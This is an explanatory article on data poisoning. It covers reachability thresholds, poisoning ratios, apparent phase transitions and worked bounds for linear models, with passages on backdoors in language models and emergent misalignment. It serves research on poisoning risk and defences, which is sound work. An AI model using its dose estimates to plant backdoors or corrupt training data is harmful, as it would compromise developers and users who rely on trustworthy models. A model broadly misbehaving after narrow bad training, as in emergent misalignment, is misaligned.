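# How much poisoned data changes a model: reachability and thresholds

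## Data poisoning, contamination fractions and what counts as an abrupt change

Data poisoning is the corruption of part of a machine-learning model's training data in a way that changes the trained model. Someone may do it deliberately, by adding altered files to a shared dataset or posting them on web pages that a developer will later scrape. It can also happen by accident, when misleading material gets into a large dataset that nobody has checked. In both cases, the practical questions are how much bad data it takes to change the model, and whether the model changes gradually or abruptly as the fraction of bad data grows.

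Published figures for how much poisoned data it takes to change a model range from a few dozen examples to more poisoned data than clean data. Part of that variation is real, and the rest comes from differences in vocabulary, because researchers aim at different outcomes, count the poison differently, and use "phase transition" for at least three different things.

### Training, gradients and one poisoned point

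Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number measuring how badly the model fits an example, averaged over a collection of examples called the training set. A very simple model has a single parameter w, which is its prediction for every example. Suppose the training set holds the values 1, 2 and 3, and the loss on a value y is ½(w − y)². The gradient is the slope of the loss as w changes, here w − y. The average gradient over the training set is w − 2, and training moves w in the opposite direction until that average is zero, at w = 2. A point where the average gradient is zero is called a stationary point.

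Adding a poisoned fourth value, 10, moves the average, and with it the stationary point, to 4. At w = 4 the clean examples have gradients of 3, 2 and 1, and the poisoned one has a gradient of −6, so the four sum to zero. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) build a general theory on this cancellation in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. They call target parameters poisoning reachable when some admissible poison brings the average gradient there to zero.

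They require only a zero gradient, not the lowest possible loss, because a neural network's loss is rarely convex. A point with zero gradient can be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point, and training may end up at a different minimum. A zero gradient at the target therefore doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

### What the poison is for

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) sorts attacks by intent. Untargeted (or indiscriminate) poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy. Targeted poisoning causes errors on chosen inputs without affecting general performance, which makes it harder to detect (*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, 2025). A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

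Research on language models adds a fourth outcome, a broad change in behavior. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples also behaves harmfully on unrelated topics. Neither test accuracy nor a trigger's success rate measures this, so researchers have to sample the model's answers on other topics and grade them.

The amount of poison an attack needs depends greatly on its aim. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier indiscriminate attack that added 3% poison and reduced a small image classifier's accuracy on handwritten digits by only 1.11 percentage points. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to classify prompts. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones produced a backdoor that worked on every triggered test prompt, while clean accuracy stayed at 95.7%, the same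 as without poison. The poison fractions in the two attacks are of the same order. But lowering overall accuracy means changing an average over everything the model has learned, while a backdoor only has to add one narrow rule that the clean data never contradicts.

### Counting the poison

There are two natural ways to state a dose. The poisoning ratio, ε, is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The contamination fraction, λ, is the poisoned share of the whole training set. With n clean examples there are εn poisoned ones and (1 + ε)n in total, which gives

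λ = ε / (1 + ε), and in the other direction ε = λ / (1 − λ).

| Poisoning ratio ε | Poisoned examples per 10,000 clean | Contamination fraction λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 300 | 2.9% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 2.48 | 24,800 | 71% |

For small doses, λ and ε are nearly equal, so confusing them does little harm. The difference grows with the dose because λ can't exceed 100%, while ε has no upper limit. The last row is a real case from Lu and colleagues, who calculated a threshold of ε = 2.48 for one set of target parameters in a three-layer network for handwritten digits. This means 2.48 poisoned examples for every clean one, so about seven in every ten examples are poisoned. Some authors use ε for the share of the whole, so the symbol alone doesn't show which number is meant.

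It also matters whether the poisoned examples are added to the clean data or replace some of it. Adding 100 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones makes λ 9.1%, while replacing 100 of the clean ones makes λ 10% and leaves only 900 clean examples. Lelle added the poison so that the model's exposure to clean data would stay the same at every dose and any change would come from the poison alone.

Studies of pre-training, the long first stage of training on a huge body of text, usually fix the total amount of training data instead. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) gave the poisoned model and its clean counterpart the same number of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so every poisoned token displaced a clean one. The measured damage therefore includes whatever the model loses by training on fewer clean tokens. That loss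 is probably negligible when 1% of the tokens are poisoned, but it may not be at 50%.

Learning theory has a harsher version of the same distinction. In the "malicious noise" model an adversary can only add points, while in the "nasty noise" model it can also remove clean ones, so it can delete the examples that would have corrected the error.

### Model stability and algorithmic stability

Model stability is how little a model's parameters or behaviour change when its training data changes, whether by one example or by half of them. Parameters and behaviour can change by different amounts, since two networks with quite different weights may give much the same answers.

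The term is easily confused with algorithmic stability, an older and narrower notion that Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, used to bound how far a model's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the strictest form, uniform stability, as the largest possible difference in loss, at any test point, between two models whose training sets differ in exactly one example.

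If replacing one example changes the loss by at most β, then k successive replacements change it by at most kβ. This guarantee weakens quickly as k grows. With β = 0.001 and 1,000 replaced examples, the bound is 1, which is no constraint on the change in an error rate, since error rates always lie between 0 and 1. The bound also doesn't determine whether the actual damage grows evenly with each replacement or arrives in one step.

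*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) notes that computing uniform stability means solving worst-case problems that are usually intractable for deep networks. Some simple learners have no finite bound. In the averaging example, one sufficiently extreme value can move w arbitrarily far. Robust statistics studies this weakness through the breakdown point, the smallest contamination fraction that can push an estimate arbitrarily far.

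### Three things called a phase transition

Suppose that in the averaging example nobody can add a value above 10. The highest w that a contamination fraction λ can produce is then 2(1 − λ) + 10λ, or 2 + 8λ. An attacker who wants w = 4 therefore needs λ to be at least 25%. This threshold is sharp, because the target is impossible below 25% and possible from there on, but the highest reachable w rises linearly with λ and doesn't jump at 25%. Lu and colleagues use "phase transition" in this sense, for the dose at which a particular outcome becomes possible. A threshold of this kind does not imply that damage jumps when the dose crosses it.

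Physicists use the term "phase transition" more strictly. *Statistical physics of inference* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2015) defines it as a point where the free energy, a quantity from which a system's average properties follow, stops being a smooth (strictly, analytic) function of a parameter such as temperature. In a first-order transition, the first derivative of the free energy jumps, and measurable quantities usually jump with it. In a second-order transition, the break is in the second derivative. The free energy of any finite system is the logarithm of a finite sum of exponentials, which is always smooth, so a true transition exists only in the limit of infinite size. Near that point, a finite system may change very rapidly, but the change is still smooth.

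Zdeborová and Krzakala also distinguish what is possible from what an efficient algorithm can find. Some problems have a "hard" region, where the data contain enough information to recover a hidden signal but no known efficient algorithm recovers it. Similarly, a suitable poison may exist even if no one can construct it.

The third thing is a curve that is steep but continuous, and most experiments that report thresholds can establish no more than that. Lelle's measurements show how easily such a curve can be mistaken for a jump. In a first sweep, with one training run per dose, the backdoor worked on 1.7% of triggered prompts at 10 poisoned examples and on 100% at 25. Lelle then did three runs at each count from 15 to 24 and found a steep, rather noisy rise. Average success was 31% at 15 examples, 56% at 19 and 94% at 24, with a dip from 79% to 69% between 21 and 22.

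Averages can also make an abrupt change look gradual. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily a backdoor passes from a teacher model to a student model trained to imitate it. For one pair of models, the backdoor's success rate was zero when triggered inputs made up 5% of the student's training data and 99.7% when they made up 10%. At 7.5%, the average over three runs was 66.5%, but the standard deviation was 57.6 points. With three runs, that is only possible if two finished near 100% and the third near zero. Lelle's runs at 15 examples, by contrast, were all fairly close to 31%, so individual runs did produce intermediate values.

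### How a pass mark can create a jump

The scoring rule can also make a smooth change look sudden. In the averaging example, w = 2 + 8λ rises in a straight line, but if success is defined as w being at least 4, the score jumps from 0 to 1 at λ = 25%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the same construction for model growth. A hidden score for the model's ability rises smoothly as the model grows, but a benchmark that records only whether that score exceeds a pass mark shows a sudden jump.

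Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about abilities that seemed to appear abruptly in larger language models. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and a correct answer needs L tokens in a row, the chance of an exact match is roughly p^L. This treats the tokens as independent, which they are not, but the approximation fits the data reasonably well. If L = 10 and p rises from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, the exact-match scores are 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7%, 34.9% and 100%. A plot of that score alone would show almost no change and then a surge. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the jump became a steady improvement. They also found that low scores came out as zero on small test sets, and that with more questions even the weaker models did better than chance.

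Both effects matter for poisoning, where a backdoor is usually measured by counting the prompts on which it worked. Lelle tested 60 prompts, so the 1.7% at 10 poisoned examples was a single prompt, and the model trained with no poison scored the same. The classifier also gave its most probable answer each time, so a prompt would switch from failure to success when the wrong label became the most likely one, even if its probability had been rising gradually. Some of the steepness in that curve may well come from the scoring.

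The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric accounts for some reported jumps but not others. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice benchmarks with continuous measures, including the probability given to the right answer, and the tipping point remained. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition from many random starting points and found that the outcomes still fell into two clusters under a continuous error score. A threshold reported in a poisoning experiment is therefore much stronger evidence of an abrupt change if it also appears in a continuous quantity such as the loss.

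### Dose and training time

An abrupt change can appear as the dose increases across models trained for the same time, or as training continues in a single model at a fixed dose. Fu and colleagues tested both. With triggered inputs at 15% of the data, the attack's success rate in one student model was low early in training, then approached 100% within the first 300 steps. Someone testing that model in its first few dozen steps could have judged it clean, though the dose was already more than enough for the attack to succeed.

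The effect of dose can also be confused with the effect of training length. If a smaller dose only takes longer to work, stopping every run at the same step will produce an apparent threshold in the dose, and longer training will shift it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested this directly with harmless data in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and counted how many facts the models memorised. Models with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the mixture or less, and accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. The transition also appeared in the validation loss, so exact-match scoring does not explain it.

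Gu and colleagues then trained one of these models at a share of 20% for 16 times as long, until each biography had come up about 3,000 times, and accuracy was still near zero. As the share fell, the training time needed to reach a given accuracy grew at first in proportion to one over the share, then exponentially or faster. These results leave open whether a low share would eventually work, but that hardly matters for anyone with a finite computing budget.

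Even where damage varies smoothly with the share of poisoned data, its size depends on how long the model has trained. Halder and colleagues measured the relative rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a language model predicts text, on clean validation data. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one at the same point in training, because a clean model's perplexity also changes during training. The height and steepness of the curve relating damage to dose kept changing as training went on, so a figure for the harm done by a given share of poison holds only for a stated length of training.

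## When a set of parameters can be reached by poisoning

Poisoning changes a model indirectly, since the attacker supplies examples and training then sets the weights. Lu and colleagues began by comparing this route with overwriting the weights directly. They used a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, and MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.13% of the test digits correctly. The 3% poisoning attack mentioned earlier, one of the most effective then available, lowered that accuracy by only 1.11 percentage points. Editing the weights directly lowered it by 86.15 points, to little better than guessing, although the edit was no larger than the weights themselves (a relative change of at most 1).

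The distance the weights moved doesn't explain the gap. Poisoning changed the weights by a relative 0.74, while a direct edit of only 0.5 lowered accuracy by 24.78 points. Even random edits of relative size 1 lowered it by 79.87 points. Retraining had evidently moved the weights a long way in directions that made little difference to accuracy. The attack may have been weak, in which case better poison would have done far more damage. It is also possible that, with so much clean data still in the training set, no poison at that dose could have produced the edited weights.

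### Cancelling the clean gradient

To separate these explanations, Lu and colleagues fix target parameters w and ask whether any poison could make training come to rest there. Write g(clean) for the average gradient of the clean data at w, and g(poison) for that of the poison. Then w is poisoning reachable at contamination fraction λ if some admissible poison gives

(1 − λ) g(clean) + λ g(poison) = 0.

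Poison is "admissible" if it meets whatever limits the attacker faces. For example, pixel values may have to stay in their valid range, or the poison may have to resemble the clean data. The theory requires only that clean data be admissible and that any blend of two admissible poisons also be admissible.

Since (1 − λ)/λ equals 1/ε, the condition is the same as g(poison) = −g(clean)/ε. The poison's average gradient must point in exactly the opposite direction to the clean data's, and it must be longer to make up for there being less poison. At a poisoning ratio of 3%, it must be about 33 times as long.

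A model has two parameters and 300 clean examples, each with gradient (2, 1) at the target parameters. The attacker can add copies of clean examples and two other kinds of point, whose gradients at the target are (−6, 0) and (0, −6). The clean gradients sum to (600, 300). Adding 100 points with gradient (−6, 0) and 50 with gradient (0, −6) brings the total to zero, so ε = 0.5 is enough. The attacker needs at least these 150 points, because the two coordinates of the clean sum add up to 900 and each poisoned point can reduce that by at most 6.

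### Any dose, a threshold or never

The general result follows from the shape of G, the set of all average gradients that admissible poison can have at a given w. G is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points also lies in G. This is because a blend of two admissible poisons is also admissible, and its average gradient is the same blend of their average gradients. In the example, G is the triangle with corners (−6, 0), (0, −6) and (2, 1).

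When a fraction λ of the training set is poisoned, the average gradient over the whole set can be any value (1 − λ) g(clean) + λg, with g in G. These values form a copy of G shrunk towards g(clean) by the factor λ, and the copy is convex because G is. The target is reachable exactly when this copy contains zero.

The copy also grows with λ. Suppose some poison works at λ, and the attacker now has a larger share, λ′. The attacker can make a fraction λ/λ′ of the new poison from the old recipe and fill the rest with copies of clean data. The training set then has the same composition as before, so its average gradient is still zero. In the example, an attacker with 240 points could use 60 of them as clean copies and split the other 180 two to one between the harmful kinds. Any target reachable at one dose is therefore reachable at every larger dose. (The convexity concerns the gradients available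 at a fixed w. The set of reachable parameters grows with the dose too, but it need not be convex.)

If the clean gradient at w isn't already zero, the dose at which w becomes reachable depends on how far G extends beyond zero in the direction opposite to g(clean).

- If G extends without limit, any dose will do, since a few points with enormous gradients can cancel any number of clean ones.
- If G extends only to a distance D, the required poison gradient, of length |g(clean)|/ε, fits inside G only when ε is at least |g(clean)|/D. This critical ratio is the reachability threshold, τ. In the example, the clean gradient has length √5 and G extends to (−4, −2), at a distance of 2√5, so τ is 0.5.
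- If G doesn't contain zero at all, no dose works, even if the attacker replaces the whole dataset.

(If zero lies on the very edge of G, so that D is zero, the target may be reachable only once all the clean data is gone.)

All of these cases occur in the averaging model with clean values of 1, 2 and 3. If poisoned values can be arbitrarily large, w = 4 is reachable at any dose. If they are capped at 10, w = 4 has the 25% threshold found earlier, and w = 11 is unreachable at any dose because every allowed value pulls w down from 11.

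Least-squares regression behaves like the uncapped average. Lu and colleagues poisoned a small regression problem and reached the target parameters at every dose they tried, though the poisoned points lay farther from the clean data at smaller doses. Most common classifiers have a threshold instead. To hold a classifier at a bad set of weights, the poison has to consist largely of examples that those weights classify correctly. Such examples already have low loss, so each exerts only a limited pull on the weights. Lu and colleagues also construct an extreme case, a loss that falls to exactly zero once an example is on the right side of the boundary. Examples that the target classifies correctly then exert no pull, so a target that misclassifies even one clean example is unreachable unless the poison replaces all the clean data. They note that this loss may not be sensible to use in practice.

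For the edited MNIST network that lost 24.78 points, they calculate a threshold of 0.98, or nearly one poisoned image for every clean one. This uses a constant for two-class problems, which they found more indicative than the one for ten classes. The bound they prove for ten classes is about a quarter as large, but a ratio of 0.25 is still about eight times the 3% used in the original comparison. So no attack limited to 3% could have produced those particular weights.

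### An earlier bound, from comparing losses

Attackers were choosing target parameters before anyone had a theory of reachability. To maximise test error directly, an attacker must work out what model each candidate set of poison would produce, and this nested optimisation problem is generally intractable to solve exactly. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, avoided it by choosing "decoy" parameters with high test error but low training error, then looking for data that would lead training to them. With 3% poison, their attacks raised a linear spam filter's error from 3% to 24%, whereas the same dose barely affected the MNIST network.

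They also proved that an attacker needs only two distinct poison points, one from each class, to produce any parameters that a more varied set can produce. The result applies to two linear classifiers, two-class logistic regression and support vector machines (SVMs), and assumes that the admissible inputs for each class form a convex set. The attacker still has to repeat the two points, and the theorem does not determine how many copies are needed.

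Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, supplied a lower bound on that size. They assume a convex loss, where training finds the model with the lowest total loss, and compare the target with a rival model. On the clean data the rival may be ahead, with a total loss lower by L(target) − L(rival). Each poisoned point can reduce this lead by at most M, the largest amount by which the rival's loss exceeds the target's on any possible example. The target can't win unless the number of poisoned points is at least

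(L(target) − L(rival)) / M,

with a correction to the top and bottom if training also penalises large weights. Every rival gives a valid bound, and the largest is the most informative.

In the averaging model with a cap of 10, consider a target of w = 4 and a rival of w = 2. Their total losses on the clean values are 7 and 1, so the target's loss is higher by 6. A poisoned 10 has a loss of 18 under the target and 32 under the rival, a difference of 14 in the target's favor, so the bound is 6/14, or 0.43 of a point. A rival at 3 gives 0.69, and one at 3.9 gives 0.97. The bound approaches 1 as the rival gets closer to the target, and a single poisoned 10 is enough to reach the target. When two models are very close together, the difference in their losses is almost exactly the gradient times the distance between them, so comparing their losses becomes equivalent to checking whether the gradients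 cancel.

Calculating the best bound for a real model is much harder because it requires searching over every possible rival and, for each one, over every possible example to find M. Skipping some rivals is safe, since it can only weaken the bound. But if the search misses the worst example, M comes out too small and the lower bound may be too high to be valid. For SVMs, the difference between two losses is piecewise linear, so a solver can find its exact maximum. For logistic regression it isn't, and Suya and colleagues could find M only approximately, so they reported no bounds for it. Lu and colleagues cite this difficulty in presenting their own threshold, which requires no training and no search over rivals.

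For SVMs, Suya and colleagues compared the bound with the number of points their attack used. They calculated the bound for the model the attack produced, which was close to the original target.

| What the target SVM does | Clean examples | Lower bound on poisoned points | Bound as a ratio ε | Points the attack used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassifies one low-income group in census data | 15,682 | 1,667 | 0.106 | 1,866 |
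| Makes about 5% errors on the digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 874 | 0.067 | 1,737 |
| Makes about 15% errors on the digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 4,904 | 0.377 | 6,192 |
| Makes about 10% errors on photos of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 15 | 0.008 | 32 |
| Makes about 30% errors on photos of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 83 | 0.046 | 169 |

On the census data, the attack was nearly optimal. On the photos, it used about twice the minimum, which could mean that a more efficient attack exists or that some unexamined rival would have given a higher bound. Suya and colleagues also proved that as their attack adds points, the trained model gets arbitrarily close to any "attainable" target, meaning one that training on some dataset could produce. This condition excludes targets that no amount of poisoned data can reach.

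### Whether training arrives at the target

In Suya and colleagues' setting, a zero gradient is enough to show that training will end at a given set of parameters, because the loss is convex and, with a suitable penalty on large weights, has a single minimum. A zero gradient doesn't guarantee this for neural networks. For example, the curve w⁴ − 2w² is flat at −1, 0 and 1, but 0 is the top of a hump, so training with small steps will end at −1 or 1 unless it starts exactly at 0.

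The lack of a guarantee casts much more doubt on the claim that poison above the threshold succeeds than on the claim that poison below it fails. If the average gradient at w isn't zero, training can't settle there, whatever the shape of the loss. It could still stop there, because developers often end training on a schedule, before the gradient has vanished. A model may also finish near w without reaching it exactly. Suya and colleagues extended their bound to models that are close to the target, which makes the bound lower. A threshold for reaching w exactly can therefore overstate the protection against a model that is almost as bad.

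Lu and colleagues note that one could add requirements on curvature or stability to the definition. In their experiments, they retrain each network from scratch on the mixed data and report its accuracy. This tests whether the poison does damage after real training, although two networks with the same accuracy can have very different weights.

### Whether anyone can find the poison

Lu and colleagues exclude the difficulty of finding suitable poison from the definition and treat it as a separate problem. That problem is convex if the attacker can blend all admissible examples in any proportions. An actual attacker must construct a limited number of whole examples, and for neural networks the search for each one is usually not convex, so it can get stuck before finding a suitable one.

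Suya and colleagues' experiments with logistic regression on the census data show how much the search matters. They gave their own attack and Koh and colleagues' attack the same budget of about 1,630 poisoned examples and the same target, a model that misclassified everyone in one low-income group. After Koh and colleagues' attack, the model still classified 95.8% of the group correctly, compared with 0.5% after the newer attack. Someone who had seen only the first result could easily have concluded that the target was out of reach.

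The threshold also depends on what poisoned data is allowed. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) applies the same zero-gradient condition to the final layer of a network whose earlier layers are frozen, and reports approximately reaching a target at a ratio of 0.1 when the poison is unconstrained. A developer who rejects malformed inputs shrinks G, which may raise the threshold. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that their attack, like most others, assumes a lot of knowledge about the victim, including the architecture and the clean training data. An attacker without that knowledge may fail even with far more poison than the threshold.

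### One behaviour, many parameters

Most attackers want low accuracy or a specific mistake rather than particular weights, and many different weights may produce that result. To account for this, Lu and colleagues replace the single target with the set of all models that behave badly enough, and count poisoning as successful if it reaches any of them. The threshold for the behaviour is then the lowest threshold of any model in the set. This definition is logically sound, but they acknowledge that the threshold may be infeasible to calculate if the set is too ambitious.

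Thresholds within such a set can differ greatly, even between models that make identical predictions. Lu and colleagues give an example with three training points on a line, at −1, 0 and 1, labelled plus, minus and plus. Logistic regression can't separate them, so the best fit gives every point a 2/3 probability of being a plus. Doubling the parameters raises that probability to 4/5. Both models predict plus everywhere, but training on the clean data alone produces the first, while reaching the second takes a poisoning ratio of about 0.67. Adding two points labelled plus at 0 is enough, because four of the five points are then pluses.

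The same thing happens with the MNIST targets. Halving the target weights left each target's accuracy unchanged but lowered the threshold from 0.98 to 0.42 for the convolutional network and from 1.15 to 0.54 for logistic regression. At a dose of 3%, poison aimed at the halved logistic-regression weights lowered accuracy by 44.11 points, compared with 22.97 points for the original target. Less confident models are easier to reach, and a threshold calculated for an overconfident target may be a poor estimate of how much poison it takes to do the same damage.

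This also limits what a threshold can show about a single planted error. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* uses the reachability theorem to estimate how much poison it takes to make a model misclassify one chosen test input. It first constructs a set of parameters that misclassifies the input, then calculates the lower bound on the poison needed to reach those parameters. The bound applies only to those parameters, and others that misclassify the same input may need less poison.

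The most direct evidence comes from an attack with no target parameters. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) optimised the poison to reduce the trained model's accuracy. They altered 1,000 of 40,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, keeping every pixel within its valid range. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. Under the same restrictions, Lu and colleagues' target-based attack lowered accuracy by less than one point. That attack had done much more damage in Lu and colleagues' own tests, and Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to the requirement that the poisoned images be valid. The new attack relies on a training procedure modified to suit the optimisation, but the same poisoned images also cut the accuracy of a conventionally trained network from 92.8% to 82.6%.

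Since 2.5% poison produced those damaged networks, their weights were reachable at that dose. Both explanations of the MNIST puzzle are therefore partly right. A 3% dose could not produce the edited weights, but the CIFAR-10 result suggests that it might have been able to produce much worse networks than the early attacks did.

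## How the reachability threshold is calculated

A model with a million parameters has a million gradient coordinates, and the poison must satisfy a million conditions at once, one to cancel each coordinate. Lu and colleagues reduce these conditions to one by taking the inner product of the gradient with the target parameters w, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. For linear models with unrestricted inputs, this one condition is as strong as the full set and gives an exact threshold. For neural networks, it gives a lower bound on the threshold. Both calculations take one pass over the clean data.

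### From many conditions to one

A linear model bases its prediction on a score, s = w·x, which is a weighted sum of the inputs x. The loss on an example depends only on this score and the example's label. Write l′ for the slope of the loss as the score changes. The example's gradient is then l′ times x, and its inner product with w is l′ times w·x, or

s × l′.

Each example therefore contributes a single number, no matter how many inputs it has. This number is the rate at which the example's loss rises as all the weights grow by the same factor.

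Let G = w·g(clean) be the average contribution of the clean data. (From here on, G is this number and no longer the set of available gradients.) Let a be the least value that one admissible example can contribute. The cancellation condition, g(clean) + ε g(poison) = 0, becomes

G + ε × (average contribution of the poison) = 0.

The average over the poison can't be lower than a. So if G is positive and a is negative, the equation has no solution unless

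ε ≥ G/|a|.

The right-hand side is the reachability threshold τ. As a contamination fraction, it is G/(G + |a|).

The averaging model is a linear model whose only input is always 1, so its score is w. For a target of 4 and clean values of 1, 2 and 3, whose mean is 2, G is 4 × (4 − 2) = 8. A poisoned value of 10 contributes 4 × (4 − 10) = −24. τ is therefore 8/24, or one third, which corresponds to a contamination fraction of 25%, as before.

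A negative G means that larger weights would fit the clean data better than the target does. The poison then has to contribute a positive amount. For the usual classification losses, that amount has no upper limit, because the loss on a misclassified example keeps growing with the size of its score. Any dose of poison can therefore reach such a target if inputs are unrestricted.

Cancelling a gradient along one direction normally leaves the other directions uncancelled. In a linear model, however, an attacker can move an input at right angles to w without changing its score. The example's contribution stays the same while the rest of its gradient changes, so the attacker can cancel the remaining coordinates without increasing the dose. In their proof, Lu and colleagues place all the poison on the line through the origin along g(clean). Every poisoned example's gradient is then a multiple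 of g(clean), so cancelling one coordinate cancels them all.

### Logistic regression

For a two-class model, let the margin m be the score, signed so that it is positive when the prediction is correct. Logistic regression uses the loss log(1 + e^(−m)), and an example with margin m contributes −m/(1 + e^m).

| Margin m | Contribution |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.189 |
| 1 | −0.269 |
| 1.28 | −0.278 |
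| 2 | −0.238 |
| 5 | −0.033 |

The contribution is close to zero both near the decision boundary, because the score is small, and far from it, because the loss has nearly flattened out. It reaches its minimum in between, where (m − 1)e^m = 1.

Solving that equation requires Lambert's W function. W(x) is the number that gives x when multiplied by its own exponential, so that W(x)e^(W(x)) = x. Dividing both sides of the equation by e turns it into (m − 1)e^(m−1) = 1/e, which gives m = 1 + W(1/e), or about 1.28. The contribution at that margin is exactly −W(1/e), about −0.28, so

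τ = G/W(1/e) ≈ 3.6G.

The most effective poisoned example is thus one that the target classifies correctly with a probability of about 78%.

Suppose the target is w = (1, 1) and the clean gradient there is (0.3, −0.1). Then G is 0.2 and τ is about 0.72. An input of (1.92, −0.64), labelled so that the target classifies it correctly, points in the same direction as the clean gradient and has a margin of 1.28. Its gradient is (−0.418, 0.139). Multiplying this by 0.72 gives (−0.3, 0.1), which cancels both coordinates of the clean gradient, although the calculation of τ used only the sum of those coordinates.

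The bound that Suya and colleagues derived by comparing the target with a rival model gives the same number. Suppose the rival is the target with all its weights reduced by a tiny proportion δ. On n clean examples, the rival's total loss is then lower than the target's by about δnG, and one poisoned example can reduce that difference by at most about δ|a|. The ratio is nG/|a|, which equals τn. The difficulty of finding the worst poisoned example stopped Suya and colleagues from reporting bounds for logistic regression, but it is easy for this rival because the search is over one number, the margin. Since τ is exact when inputs are unrestricted, no other rival can give a higher bound in that case, though one might when inputs are restricted.

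### Other losses, and an all-or-nothing case

The formula works for any loss that depends only on the margin, once *a* is known. The table assumes unrestricted inputs and a positive *G*.

| Loss | Size of a | Threshold τ |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss (support vector machines) | 1 | G |
| Exponential loss (AdaBoost) | 0.37 | 2.7G |
| Logistic loss | 0.28 | 3.6G |
| Smoothed perceptron loss | 0 | none; no dose is enough |

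The rows don't rank these methods by safety, because the same target has a different G under each loss.

The last row is the artificial loss from the previous section, which is zero for every correctly classified example. Because this loss is flat at the decision boundary, no example can contribute a negative amount, so a is zero. If a target misclassifies any clean example, its G is positive and no poison can offset it. A target that classifies every clean example correctly has a G of zero and is reachable at any dose. With any loss that still slopes downwards at the boundary, examples just on the correct side contribute a negative amount, so a is negative and τ is finite.

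### The three-point example in full

Lu and colleagues use three points, at −1 (plus), 0 (minus) and 1 (plus). These points form the smallest dataset on which logistic regression has a best fit. The model has a slope, which multiplies the position, and an offset b, which multiplies a constant input of 1.

When the slope is zero, all three points have the score b. Each plus point has an offset gradient of −1/(1 + e^b), and the minus point has e^b/(1 + e^b). Together they come to

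(e^b − 2)/(1 + e^b),

which is zero when e^b = 2. The slope gradients of the two outer points cancel because the points lie at equal distances on either side of zero. So the clean optimum is (0, ln 2), with an offset of about 0.69.

The target is twice that, (0, 2 ln 2), so the offset b is about 1.39 and e^b is 4. The offset gradients add up to 2/5 and average 0.133. Multiplying this average by the offset gives G = 0.185, and dividing G by 0.2785 gives τ = 0.664. (Lu and colleagues round the constants earlier and get 0.67.) The contamination fraction is 40%.

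The two added plus points that exactly produce this target give a ratio of 0.667, which differs slightly from 0.664 because of the offset. Any ordinary point scores 1.39 under this target, whatever its position, while the most effective score is 1.28. To get that score, the attacker would have to change the constant input from 1 to 0.92, but the constant isn't part of the data in normal training. With 1,000 copies of each clean point, the formula gives a minimum of 1,992 poisoned points, while the real minimum is 2,000.

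### Shrinking the target

Every model in the next table predicts plus everywhere. They differ only in confidence.

| Target offset | Probability of plus | G | τ | Contamination fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ln 2 | 94% | 0.761 | 2.73 | 73% |
| 2 ln 2 | 80% | 0.185 | 0.66 | 40% |
| 1.5 ln 2 | 74% | 0.075 | 0.27 | 21% |
| ln 2 | 67% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 ln 2 | 59% | −0.028 | 0 | any above 0% |

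Lu and colleagues trace this to a mismatch between training and testing. A prediction depends only on the sign of the score, so scaling the weights leaves it unchanged, but the training loss also depends on the score's size.

They also tested the effect on this example. With poison at a ratio of 0.52, their search could not bring the gradient at (0, 2 ln 2) to zero at any learning rate they tried. They then divided the target by 1.1, which lowered its threshold to 0.51, and the search succeeded immediately.

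The same thing happens for any logistic-regression target, because G measures how the clean loss changes as the target grows. As a target shrinks in a straight line towards zero, it either reaches a point where the clean loss is lowest along that line, and G and τ are zero there, or it shrinks all the way to the origin, with τ approaching zero on the way. The second case applies to targets that have a higher clean loss than zero weights at every positive scale.

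*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) had already found the same constant and much the same scaling effect. It calculates how many examples a teacher needs to produce a given model when there is no other training data and the teacher only has to overcome a penalty on large weights. For logistic regression without an offset, the number is the penalty's strength times the squared length of w, divided by 0.2785 and rounded up. With a penalty strength of 1 and a squared length of 5, that is 18 examples. Halving the weights reduces the number to 5. If only the decision boundary matters, the teacher can scale down the target weights until one example is enough, or two if the model has an offset. Liu and Zhu name data poisoning as an application, with the attacker as the teacher.

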